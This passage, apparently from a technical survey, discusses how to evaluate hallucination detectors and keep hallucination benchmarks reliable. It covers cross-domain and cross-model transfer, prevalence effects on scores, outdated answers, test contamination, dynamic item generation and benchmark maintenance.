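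Matched pairs instead keep the evidence the same and change the answer. For HaluEval, one can build them by selecting questions whose right and false answers are about equally long, or by rewriting both answers as similar sentences, such as "U.S. Highway 60 gives access to Zilpo Road" and "U.S. Highway 70 gives access to Zilpo Road". A detector earns a point for each pair only if it accepts the right answer and rejects the false one. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that guesses each verdict at random scores 25% on average.

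The final check is to have people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or any detector's output. If they find 10 wrong labels among 200, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A perfect detector would score about 95% on the original labels, and one that scored 99% would probably be reproducing some of the errors. Items flagged using item response theory are also worth relabelling, but they belong in a separate count because their labels are much more likely to be wrong.

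## Testing whether results carry over to other domains, models and tasks

A detector that passes every check for shortcuts can still fail when the material changes. Suppose a company tests a detector on planted errors in one model's answers to history questions, then uses it on tax questions, summaries, another model's answers, or errors that nobody planted. Each change can lower accuracy for different reasons, so each needs its own test.

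### New topics

Ji and colleagues divided ANAH's test sentences into two equal halves. One half covers topics that the annotator models never saw in training. The other half has new questions about familiar topics, so the annotators had already seen the reference documents. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Annotator model | New questions, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out its evidence, 20 billion parameters | 81.81 | 80.21 |
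| Writes out its evidence, 7 billion | 78.12 | 77.89 |
| Only picks a label, 20 billion | 75.95 | 72.10 |
| Only picks a label, 7 billion | 70.86 | 69.15 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that anyone extending the dataset should add new topics before more questions on existing ones. All four annotators did slightly worse on new topics, but the evidence is weak. With about 780 sentences in each half, the margin of error on a difference is about four percentage points. All four also labelled the same sentences, so their results aren't independent.

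The kind of topic made more difference. One 7-billion-parameter annotator was 84% accurate on places, 80% on things, 77% on people and 73% on events. Someone who mostly checks answers about historical events can expect more labelling errors than the average suggests. The new topics came from the same encyclopedias and had the same style of question, so this test gives little evidence of how accurate the annotator would be in other domains, such as tax.

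### New tasks and domains

Larger changes cause much larger drops. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer to a medical question would be wrong. They used two sets of exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and two sets of biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically. For the medical model BioMistral, a classifier trained on MedMCQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on that set but 0.49 on the expert-labelled research questions, which is no better than guessing.

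The table averages their results over all pairs of question sets:

| Model | AUROC on the training set's own questions | AUROC on a different set |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.69 |

All four sets are medical, so a change of subject can't explain the drop, but the type of question may. For Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, classifiers trained on one exam scored 0.76 and 0.82 on the other. A classifier trained on the expert-labelled research questions scored 0.90 on the generated ones, but classifiers trained on research questions scored only 0.54–0.59 on exams.

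In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested an earlier finding that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucination. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Some pairs of domains did better than that cross-domain average, with classifiers trained on legal questions scoring 0.70 on science and those trained on science scoring 0.72 on law. But a classifier trained on code scored only 0.21 on one model's answers to moral questions, which means it mostly ranked right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones.

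Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination mechanisms, but their domains also differ in task. The financial questions ask whether a phrase is positive or negative, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw. Any wrong answer counts as a "hallucination". A classifier might therefore learn to detect which option the model is about to choose rather than whether that option is right. If most wrong answers were "yes" in one domain and "no" in another, a classifier trained on the first would tend to label right answers wrong and wrong answers right in the second. Using the same kind of question in all six domains would help separate the effect of subject from that of task.

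Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, compared detectors on HaluBench, a benchmark that combines six sources. These detectors use attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one. One of them, RAUQ, needs no labelled examples. The others used about 150 labelled answers per source to choose a single setting, such as which layer to read. The table shows the AUROC on each source after the researchers had chosen the setting on the other five:

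| Detector | RAGTruth | CovidQA | PubMedQA | FinanceBench | DROP | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Sink rate (one part of INTRYGUE) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LLM-Check | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| TOHA | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
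| Lookback Lens | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

No detector scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, which covers financial filings, whichever sources the researchers used to choose the setting. Each source had only 138–166 test answers, and the margin of error was typically about 0.09, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

Volodichev and colleagues conclude that RAUQ and INTRYGUE do carry over. When they chose INTRYGUE's setting on a single source, its average AUROC on the other five was at most 0.01 lower. A simplified version of Lookback Lens dropped by 0.15, to 0.51. RAUQ has no setting to choose, so this test could not lower its score. But a detector that needs no retuning can still be useless in a new domain. INTRYGUE's setting hardly affects its scores, but its AUROC ranges from 0.92 on HaluEval to 0.41 on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require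 arithmetic.

One possible reason is that benchmarks contain different mixes of errors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four causes of error: the model lacks the knowledge, has learned something false, is distracted by a misleading word in the question, or reasons inconsistently. In the paper's example, a question asks for a musician linked to Warner Bros. Records who was not in a group called the All-Stars. The model picks Eric Clapton, who was in the group, possibly because it associates him strongly with the record label.

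Tong and colleagues' detector removes the most influential keyword and checks how the model's preference changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists that the model had the facts to answer. They say the signal transfers across models and benchmarks, but they expect it to work best on errors caused by distraction. For inconsistent reasoning they recommend measures of uncertainty, and for unreliable knowledge they recommend outside evidence. A detector suited to one of these causes could easily fail on a benchmark where most errors have another cause.

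### New writing models

A detector that reads only text can check answers from any model, but different models make different mistakes. When Ji and colleagues asked how Victor Hugo gained wider fame in 1831, Qwen-7B correctly named *Notre-Dame de Paris*, while Baichuan2-7B named *Les Misérables*, which was published three decades later. Neither model had written any of ANAH's training answers. An annotator model trained on ANAH was 76.8% accurate on Qwen-7B's answers and 77.6% on Baichuan2-7B's, roughly two to four points below the results on ANAH's main test.

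Detectors that read internal activity have a more basic problem, because a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the hundredth number in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth in another. In a pilot experiment, *CHORD* trained detectors on one model's numbers and tested them on another's. The AUROC was 0.47–0.52 across five pairs of models. Replacing the raw numbers with summaries weighted by how much the numbers differ between words, between layers and between parts of the list raised it to 0.69–0.73. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored about 0.75 in the same test.

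The full CHORD detector learns which of these relations matter. During training, it repeatedly sets aside one of the training models and favours changes that also help on that model. In tests on whole model families left out of training, it averaged 0.79–0.83 on six Llama and Qwen models, compared with 0.71–0.74 for the best method without training and about 0.5 for the other trained detectors. When training did not set models aside in this way, the average for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

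These results are good evidence that a detector can work on an unfamiliar model. But CHORD's training and test questions come from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector still works when both the model and the subject change.

Another approach is to have one fixed model read every answer, whoever wrote it. Volodichev and colleagues had small Qwen3 models read the document and the finished answer, then applied a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. With a 4-billion-parameter reader, the AUROC was about 0.88 on RAGTruth and HaluBench and 0.82 on TRIVIA+. However, they trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, so these figures don't measure transfer between benchmarks.

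Detection methods that need no training can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *HalluScan* compares six methods on answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Three of the methods, including semantic entropy and an LLM judge, tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Semantic entropy relies on a model's answers varying more when it hallucinates, but these models' answers varied more when they were correct.

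HalluScan's remedy is to reverse the scores, which changes an AUROC of *A* to 1 − *A*. A user needs labelled answers to know whether to do this, and it can lower the AUROC. The method that checks answers against retrieved documents had an overall AUROC of 0.454 after reversal. If the same reversal was applied to every answer, the AUROC was 0.546 before.

### From planted errors to natural ones

HaluBench includes natural errors from RAGTruth and planted errors from HaluEval, so its results offer a small test of whether a ranking of detectors on planted errors holds for natural ones. INTRYGUE and the sink rate came first and second on both. The other four detectors ranked in the order RAUQ, LLM-Check, TOHA and Lookback Lens on HaluEval, and in the reverse order on RAGTruth. Some of the gaps on RAGTruth are within the margin of error, but RAUQ's drop from 0.85 on HaluEval to 0.58 on RAGTruth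 is too large to be due to chance.

The ranking of LLM judges was much more stable. Volodichev and colleagues tested nine judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth, TRIVIA+ and HaluBench as a whole, which includes HaluEval's planted errors. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

| Judge | HaluBench | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.859 | 0.909 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.855 | 0.878 | 0.774 |
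| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.755 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.664 |
| Command-R7B | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.624 |

The same three judges led in the same order on all three benchmarks. Across all nine judges, the rank correlation between HaluBench and TRIVIA+, which contains only natural errors, was 0.95. The scores were less stable. Phi-4-mini looked usable on HaluBench but did little better than guessing on RAGTruth. A benchmark with planted errors may therefore be good enough to choose between judges of very different ability, but not to predict how well the chosen judge will work.

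Gu and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction by applying their ANAH-v2 annotator, which had learned from models' natural errors, to HaluEval's question-answering items without further training. It was 81.54% accurate. On HalluQA, a set of Chinese questions designed to mislead models, it reached 94.44%. The HalluQA result covers only the items that came with a reference document in text form.

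GPT-4 scored 65.05% and 62.81% on the same two benchmarks. The HaluEval figure comes from another paper. The comparison favours the annotator if GPT-4 had to judge from memory, as in HaluEval's usual test. The annotator also did worse on HaluEval than the simple length rule.

Most of this ability to transfer came from the original human-checked labels. The first version of the annotator scored 79.85% on HaluEval and 91.74% on HalluQA. The final version's much larger training set raised these scores by 1.7 and 2.7 points.

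### How prevalence changes a score

A detector's score can change between domains even if the detector works equally well in both, because the share of hallucinated answers can differ. In HalluScan, automatic labeling marked 93% of answers as hallucinated in the science domain and only 2.5% in the commonsense domain. The science questions came from TruthfulQA, and the commonsense questions came from a multiple-choice science test for schools.

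Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both domains:

| | Science, 93% hallucinated | Commonsense, 2.5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 17% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 90% |
| F1 from flagging every answer | 0.96 | 0.05 |

F1 and accuracy are both misleading in the commonsense domain, where the detector appears to fail by F1 but to improve by accuracy. Its F1 of 0.89 in science is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every answer would give a higher F1.

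HalluScan's transfer test has this problem. For each detection method, HalluScan chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 in one domain, then applied it in the others. Cut-offs chosen on science questions gave an average F1 of 0.85 in science, 0.82 on general questions and 0.06 in the commonsense domain. Flagging every answer would have given about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05. The scores therefore don't show that the methods transferred successfully in the first two domains or stopped working in the third. HalluScan also attributes the pattern mainly to the domains' different hallucination rates.

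Differences in hallucination rate between sets of answers can distort even AUROC when researchers pool the sets. In HalluScan's commonsense domain, a method that compares repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.93. Only five of the 200 answers were hallucinated, and all five came from one model, SmolLM2. A detector that only identified which answers came from SmolLM2 would score 0.88. Among SmolLM2's answers alone, the method scored 0.78. According to the automatic labels, the other three models made no mistakes on 50 questions each. That is surprising for such small models, so the labels may have missed some errors.

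The medical study's main results are also hard to interpret. Vankadaru and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 on all four question sets combined. PMC-LLaMA was wrong on about 75% of MedQA questions but only 7% of the generated research questions, so knowing the type of question already helps predict whether the answer is wrong. The table compares the reported scores with those of a hypothetical detector that knows only which set a question came from. The second column was calculated from the published counts and is not in the paper.

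| Model | Reported AUROC | AUROC from knowing the question set |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA, a classifier would get almost the whole reported score just by identifying which question set each question came from. This is not true for Llama, whose classifiers also did well within each set. Reporting results separately for each set keeps differences between the sets from raising the score.

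### How to test for transfer

The evaluator should hold out whole domains rather than random questions. With legal, medical and financial answers, the evaluator would train the detector on two domains, test it on the third, and repeat until each domain has been the test set. The evaluator should make every choice that affects the detector, including the layer and the cut-off, before the test, so that the test domain doesn't influence those choices.

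Tests should also hold out the models that wrote the answers. It is safer to hold out a whole model family, because models from one developer often share training data and style. Testing a new domain and a new model family separately shows whether a drop in performance comes from the domain or the model. A final test should change both. For example, a detector meant for Qwen's legal answers would train only on medical and financial answers from other families.

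An evaluation should report sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and the number of answers separately for each combination of domain and writing model, because an average could hide a result like INTRYGUE's 0.41 on DROP. It also helps to report the scores of a detector that flags every answer and of one that uses only the domain and the writing model.

Before relying on a detector, its users should have people label a random sample of the answers it will check. If 20% of 200 sampled answers are hallucinated, users can estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 12 percentage points and a specificity of 90% to within about five. That is precise enough to identify a detector that has stopped working or that flags sound answers more often than hallucinated ones. If only 2.5% are hallucinated, the sample will contain about five hallucinations, too few to measure sensitivity. If 93% are hallucinated,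 it will contain only about 14 sound answers, so the estimate of specificity will be uncertain. In either case, people need to label more answers.

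## Keeping a benchmark current as facts and models change

A benchmark that is reliable today may not be in two years. Some of its answers will be out of date, and some of its questions will have entered models' training data. The best models may get nearly every item right, and people may have started using models in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model now loses a point for the correct answer. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such items in five popular factuality benchmarks. They had a language model pick out the questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the benchmarks' own answers. The table gives percentages of the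 time-sensitive questions, not of whole benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Released | Benchmark's answer differs from the current one | GPT-4o-mini lost a point for the current answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

These figures are probably too high. BoolQ has only yes-or-no questions, so even random answers would differ from the benchmark's about half the time, and 64% suggests a fault in the comparison. For the Natural Questions figure to be right, GPT-4o-mini must have given the current answer to almost every outdated question, although its training data ended in 2023. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so its own answers could contain the same mistakes.

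Outdated questions also make up a much smaller share of a whole benchmark than of its time-sensitive questions. The TruthfulQA percentages are consistent with 59 outdated questions out of 160 time-sensitive ones. Those 59 would be about 7% of the benchmark's 817 questions.

An answer can go out of date and then become correct again. According to TruthfulQA, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand decriminalised the drug after the benchmark came out, but later reversed the decision.

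Faithfulness labels go out of date more slowly than factuality labels because the reference document stays the same. When Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the passages that come with BoolQ, its answers moved away from current facts and towards the benchmark's old answers. A model should follow the passage in a test of faithfulness, even though doing so here would be a failure in a test of factuality. HaluEval's summary labels and ANAH's labels therefore remain valid for their documents, but HaluEval's question-answering items can go out of date because models judge them from memory.

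### Memorised items and saturated tests

Suppose a model hallucinates on 30% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised the correct answers to 40% of a benchmark. It can only go wrong on the other 60%, so its measured rate is 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. In general:

measured rate = (1 − memorised share) × true rate

Memorised test items can make a less reliable model look better. If a model has a true hallucination rate of 30% but has memorised the correct answers to 40% of the benchmark, its measured rate is 18%. It then scores slightly better than a model with a true rate of 20% and no memorised items. Dividing 18% by 0.6 recovers the true rate, but evaluators seldom know the memorised share, and the formula assumes that the memorised questions were no easier than the rest. If a memorised answer is out of date, the benchmark may still mark it correct even though it misinforms users.

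Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, but this often fails. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased and translated test items got past standard filters, and a model with 13 billion parameters that overfit to these items matched GPT-4's scores. Keeping the questions private helps for a while, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that even FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, could leak into training data over time because its items don't change.

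A benchmark can also become too easy. By December 2024, many leading models had hallucination rates below 5% on Vectara's summarisation test, and Bang and colleagues call the test "somewhat saturated" for such models. If two models have rates of 1% and 2% on 500 summaries, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so the 1-point gap could be due to chance.

### Conversations and other new uses

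Most of the older benchmarks ask one question at a time, but people now hold long conversations with models. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test how models handle misleading medical conversations and questions about case reports. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add traps to realistic material, and physicians checked the results. In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant blames stress and recommends rest. The user then asks how best to rest. A good reply has to correct the earlier advice and tell the user to seek emergency care. A single-question test can't measure whether a model corrects earlier mistakes in a conversation.

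DeepSeek-R1 judged each reply against a list of about four criteria. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model failed, in percent:

| Model | Conversations | Case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3 | about 48 |

The last figure is calculated from the paper's other rates. GPT-4.1 did as well as Gemini in conversations but much worse on case reports, so a result in one format doesn't reliably predict the result in the other. Gemini wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 graded its own replies, either of which could have biased the comparison. The rates are for deliberately misleading material, so they don't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary medical use.

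MHB is itself a static benchmark. The earlier turns of each conversation are already written, and the tested model adds only the last reply, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would build on its own earlier mistakes.

Web search can also distort a model's score. The model may lose points for answering with facts newer than the benchmark's, or gain points by finding the benchmark's published answers.

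### Refreshing a test and checking live answers

"Real-time" or "adaptive" evaluation can mean replacing test items before each round, which helps in comparing models. It can also mean checking answers while a system runs, for example to hold back a reply that looks wrong. Q², HaluEval and ANAH differ in which of these they can do:

| Instrument | Refreshing a test | Checking live answers |
|---|---|---|
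| Q² | Can score replies to new questions, given a document for each | Yes, given a current document |
| HaluEval | The items are fixed, but its method can produce new ones from recent questions and answers | No |
| ANAH | The labelled sentences are fixed, but an annotator model can label answers to new questions, given documents | Yes, using an annotator model and a current document |

A live check is only as current as the document it uses. If an old page lists China as the most populous country, Q² will accept "China" and reject "India". Using a newer page for the check fixes both errors, but the score no longer measures how faithful the reply was to the page the chatbot received.

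When inconsistent replies are rare, most of Q²'s flags are false alarms, so it would be better to send flagged replies to a slower, more accurate check than to block them all.

### How dynamic benchmarks make new items

For the short questions in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generate a new set for each evaluation:

1. They sort 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the network of links between pages. This is a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. They then pick 500 pages from each group.
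2. They choose a random section of each page, and a language model writes a question that the section fully answers.
3. In a separate step, the language model answers the question from the section. If it can't, or if the answer is longer than ten words, they discard the question.
4. The model being tested answers the questions without seeing the sections.
5. Llama 3.1 70B decides whether the model declined to answer and, if not, whether the answer was correct. Unverifiable answers count as hallucinations.

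Drawing equally from the ten groups keeps the difficulty similar from one round to the next. For a model with a hallucination rate of 45%, picking 5,000 questions at random would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The reported average standard deviation, just under 1.01 points, is not much higher.

But new questions don't necessarily cover new facts. The Wikipedia pages come from a collection published in September 2023, so questions generated from it in 2026 would still be about the world as it was in 2023. This suits Bang and colleagues, who don't count outdated knowledge as hallucination, but not someone who wants to test current knowledge.

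HalluLens also includes questions about things that don't exist, whose names mix words from the names of real species or medicines. GPT-4o treated 66% of these names as real, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 405B. The questions have no answers to memorise, although developers could train a model to reject any unfamiliar name.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) alters existing questions instead of writing new ones. It starts with a question and a passage that leading models handle correctly. A language model then introduces a flaw by following one of 176 written instructions. For example, it might change a company report so that revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another. The instructions cover six kinds of flaw, including missing information and false premises, at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the tested model should still answer. At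 the other two, it should decline and identify the flaw, because the passage no longer supports a reliable answer.

Several models write these altered items, and an item survives only if every model approves it. This rule is useful because the models disagreed widely, with a kappa as low as 0.06 between some of them. On one set of items, they also approved an average of 91% of their own work but only 82% of each other's. Even after this filtering, a human expert checked 180 items from each of the two resulting benchmarks and passed only 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

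Muhamed and colleagues also make a mathematical case for fresh items. Suppose an evaluator wants the measured score to stay within *ε* of the score a model would get on all possible current items. If the test has *n* fixed items, and the true score has drifted by up to Δ since they were written, the chance of a larger error is at most:

2 × exp(−2*n*(*ε* − Δ)²), as long as Δ is less than *ε*

With 1,000 items and a tolerance of five points, this limit is 1.3% without drift but 90% after a drift of three points. Once the drift reaches five points, the formula gives no guarantee. Using fresh items each round removes Δ, so the limit stays at 1.3% per round, and the limit on the chance of at least one such error in ten rounds is about 13%. This assumes that the new items are a random sample of what the evaluator wants to measure, which is false if the generator writes flawed or unusually easy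 items.

### How far rankings move

If a static benchmark is badly contaminated, fresh items should change the ranking of models. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested this in *SSP-Bench* by generating new factual questions from Wikipedia and comparing the results with the static hallucination scores in aiXamine. The top four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o) kept their places. Across all the models, ranks changed by 3.5 places on average and by nine at most. The two rankings put 78% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.567).

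Rankings also differ from one fresh test to another. When Deniz and colleagues generated three separate sets of questions, the resulting rankings agreed on about 87% of model pairs. The other 13% were reversed, compared with 22% between a static and a fresh test, so the choice of questions alone could account for more than half of the reversals between static and fresh tests.

Much of the remaining disagreement between the new and static rankings may arise because the static score combines several kinds of test. The new ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking on SimpleQA's short factual questions (tau 0.695) but poorly with the ranking on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions (0.289). These results are weak evidence that contamination distorted the static ranking.

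Many of the changes in rank also reflect tiny differences in score. Gemma 4 31B fell from fifth place to 14th, but the models from fourth to 14th place on the new test all scored between 89.1% and 91.0%. Deniz and colleagues chose questions on which models disagree, which helps rank the models but makes the scores a poor estimate of how often the models hallucinate on ordinary questions.

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for general knowledge. They tested each model on 1,000 questions drawn from a private bank of 220,000, based on Chinese university exams. The resulting model rankings had rank correlations of 0.657–0.714 with those from three static tests, and they attribute the differences to contamination. But the comparison covered only six models, none of which moved more than two places, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

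For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of questions and asked models to restore them. DeepSeek-V3 restored 136 questions from the public benchmark C-Eval and 80 from the private bank, which suggests that it had trained on some of the public ones. However, o3-mini restored 75 private questions and only 45 from C-Eval. Zhang and colleagues have since published the entire bank, so new models can train on it.

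### Why new items are not a complete solution

A model may be able to answer a new question from old knowledge. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the published fact-check. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for 17–29% of the claims to count as potentially contaminated. One of these claims was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it by knowing that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

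With web search available, all six models did better on the flagged claims than on the others, by 2 to 11 points of F1. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best on the flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 did best on the rest. The effect on an overall score is smaller because only a fifth of the claims were flagged. Gemini 3.0 Flash was 74.6% accurate on the flagged claims and 66.8% on the rest, so the flagged claims raised its overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

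Part of the gap may exist because the flagged claims concern well-documented facts and are easier to check. The method also flagged more claims for GPT-4o-mini (23%) than for GPT-5.2 (17%), although GPT-4o-mini's training data ended almost two years earlier, so the method doesn't simply detect recent training data.

Old knowledge is a problem when a test measures whether a system can find new evidence, but not for the short questions in HalluLens, which are meant to test what a model learned in training.

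Generated items also contain errors. Bang and colleagues found that 97.2% of a sample of HalluLens's generated answers were correct. The remaining 2.8% make little difference to the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 45% of the time. But a model with a true error rate of 5% would appear to be wrong about 7.7% of the time, because its correct answers to the faulty items would be marked wrong. Faithfulness tests are even harder to renew automatically. Bang and colleagues kept existing benchmarks for that part of HalluLens because a model grading answers against a document could misread the document.

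Changing the items also makes progress harder to track over time. *Agent Island* (2026) makes this point about replacing saturated tasks with harder ones. Even when two sets are equally difficult, a model's scores on them will differ by chance. With 500 items and a hallucination rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 2.6 points. The margin for the difference between two rounds with different items is √2 times as large, or about 3.7 points. An apparent improvement from 10% to 7% could therefore be due to chance. Measuring such a change to within one point would take about 6,900 items per round.

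Testing both models on the same items gives a more precise comparison. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 500 items, and its successor corrects 25 of them but makes 10 new ones. The error rate again falls from 10% to 7%, but the margin of error on the change is now only about 2.3 points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although the newer model may have memorised some of the items.

### A maintenance procedure

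Anyone who runs a hallucination benchmark for more than a few months can limit these problems as follows:

1. Date every item. Record when someone last confirmed the answer and when it needs checking again. Where possible, put the date in the question. "Which country had the most people in 2020?" has a more stable answer than "Which country has the most people?"

2. Keep every version of the reference documents, with the date of each. When a document changes, recheck the labels that depend on it and save them as a new version. Older results then remain reproducible.

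3. Keep a fixed anchor set and a fresh private set. The anchor set shows change on the same items, and the fresh set shows whether the change extends to unseen ones. Measure the gap between them when both are new. If a later model hallucinates on 18% of 500 anchor items and 30% of 500 fresh ones, the margin of error on the gap is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model may have memorised anchor items, or the fresh ones may be harder.

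4. Run an unchanged older model on every fresh set to distinguish these explanations. If its rate also rises, the new items are probably harder. An open model is best for this, because a company can withdraw or alter a model that it hosts. Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea when they divide each model's score by that of a reference model on the same questions.

5. Retire saturated items from the fresh set, but leave them in the anchor set. If a 500-item set produces 50 errors and the evaluator removes 200 items that every model gets right, the rate jumps from 10% to 16.7% without any change in the models. The shortened set needs a new version number, and older models need new scores on it.

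6. Sample live use. Have people label a random selection of recent answers, together with the earlier conversation and any documents the system retrieved. With 200 answers and a rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four points. Answers that users or a detector have flagged are useful for finding new kinds of error, but only the random sample can estimate the overall rate. With personal details removed, the errors it reveals can become items in the next fresh set.
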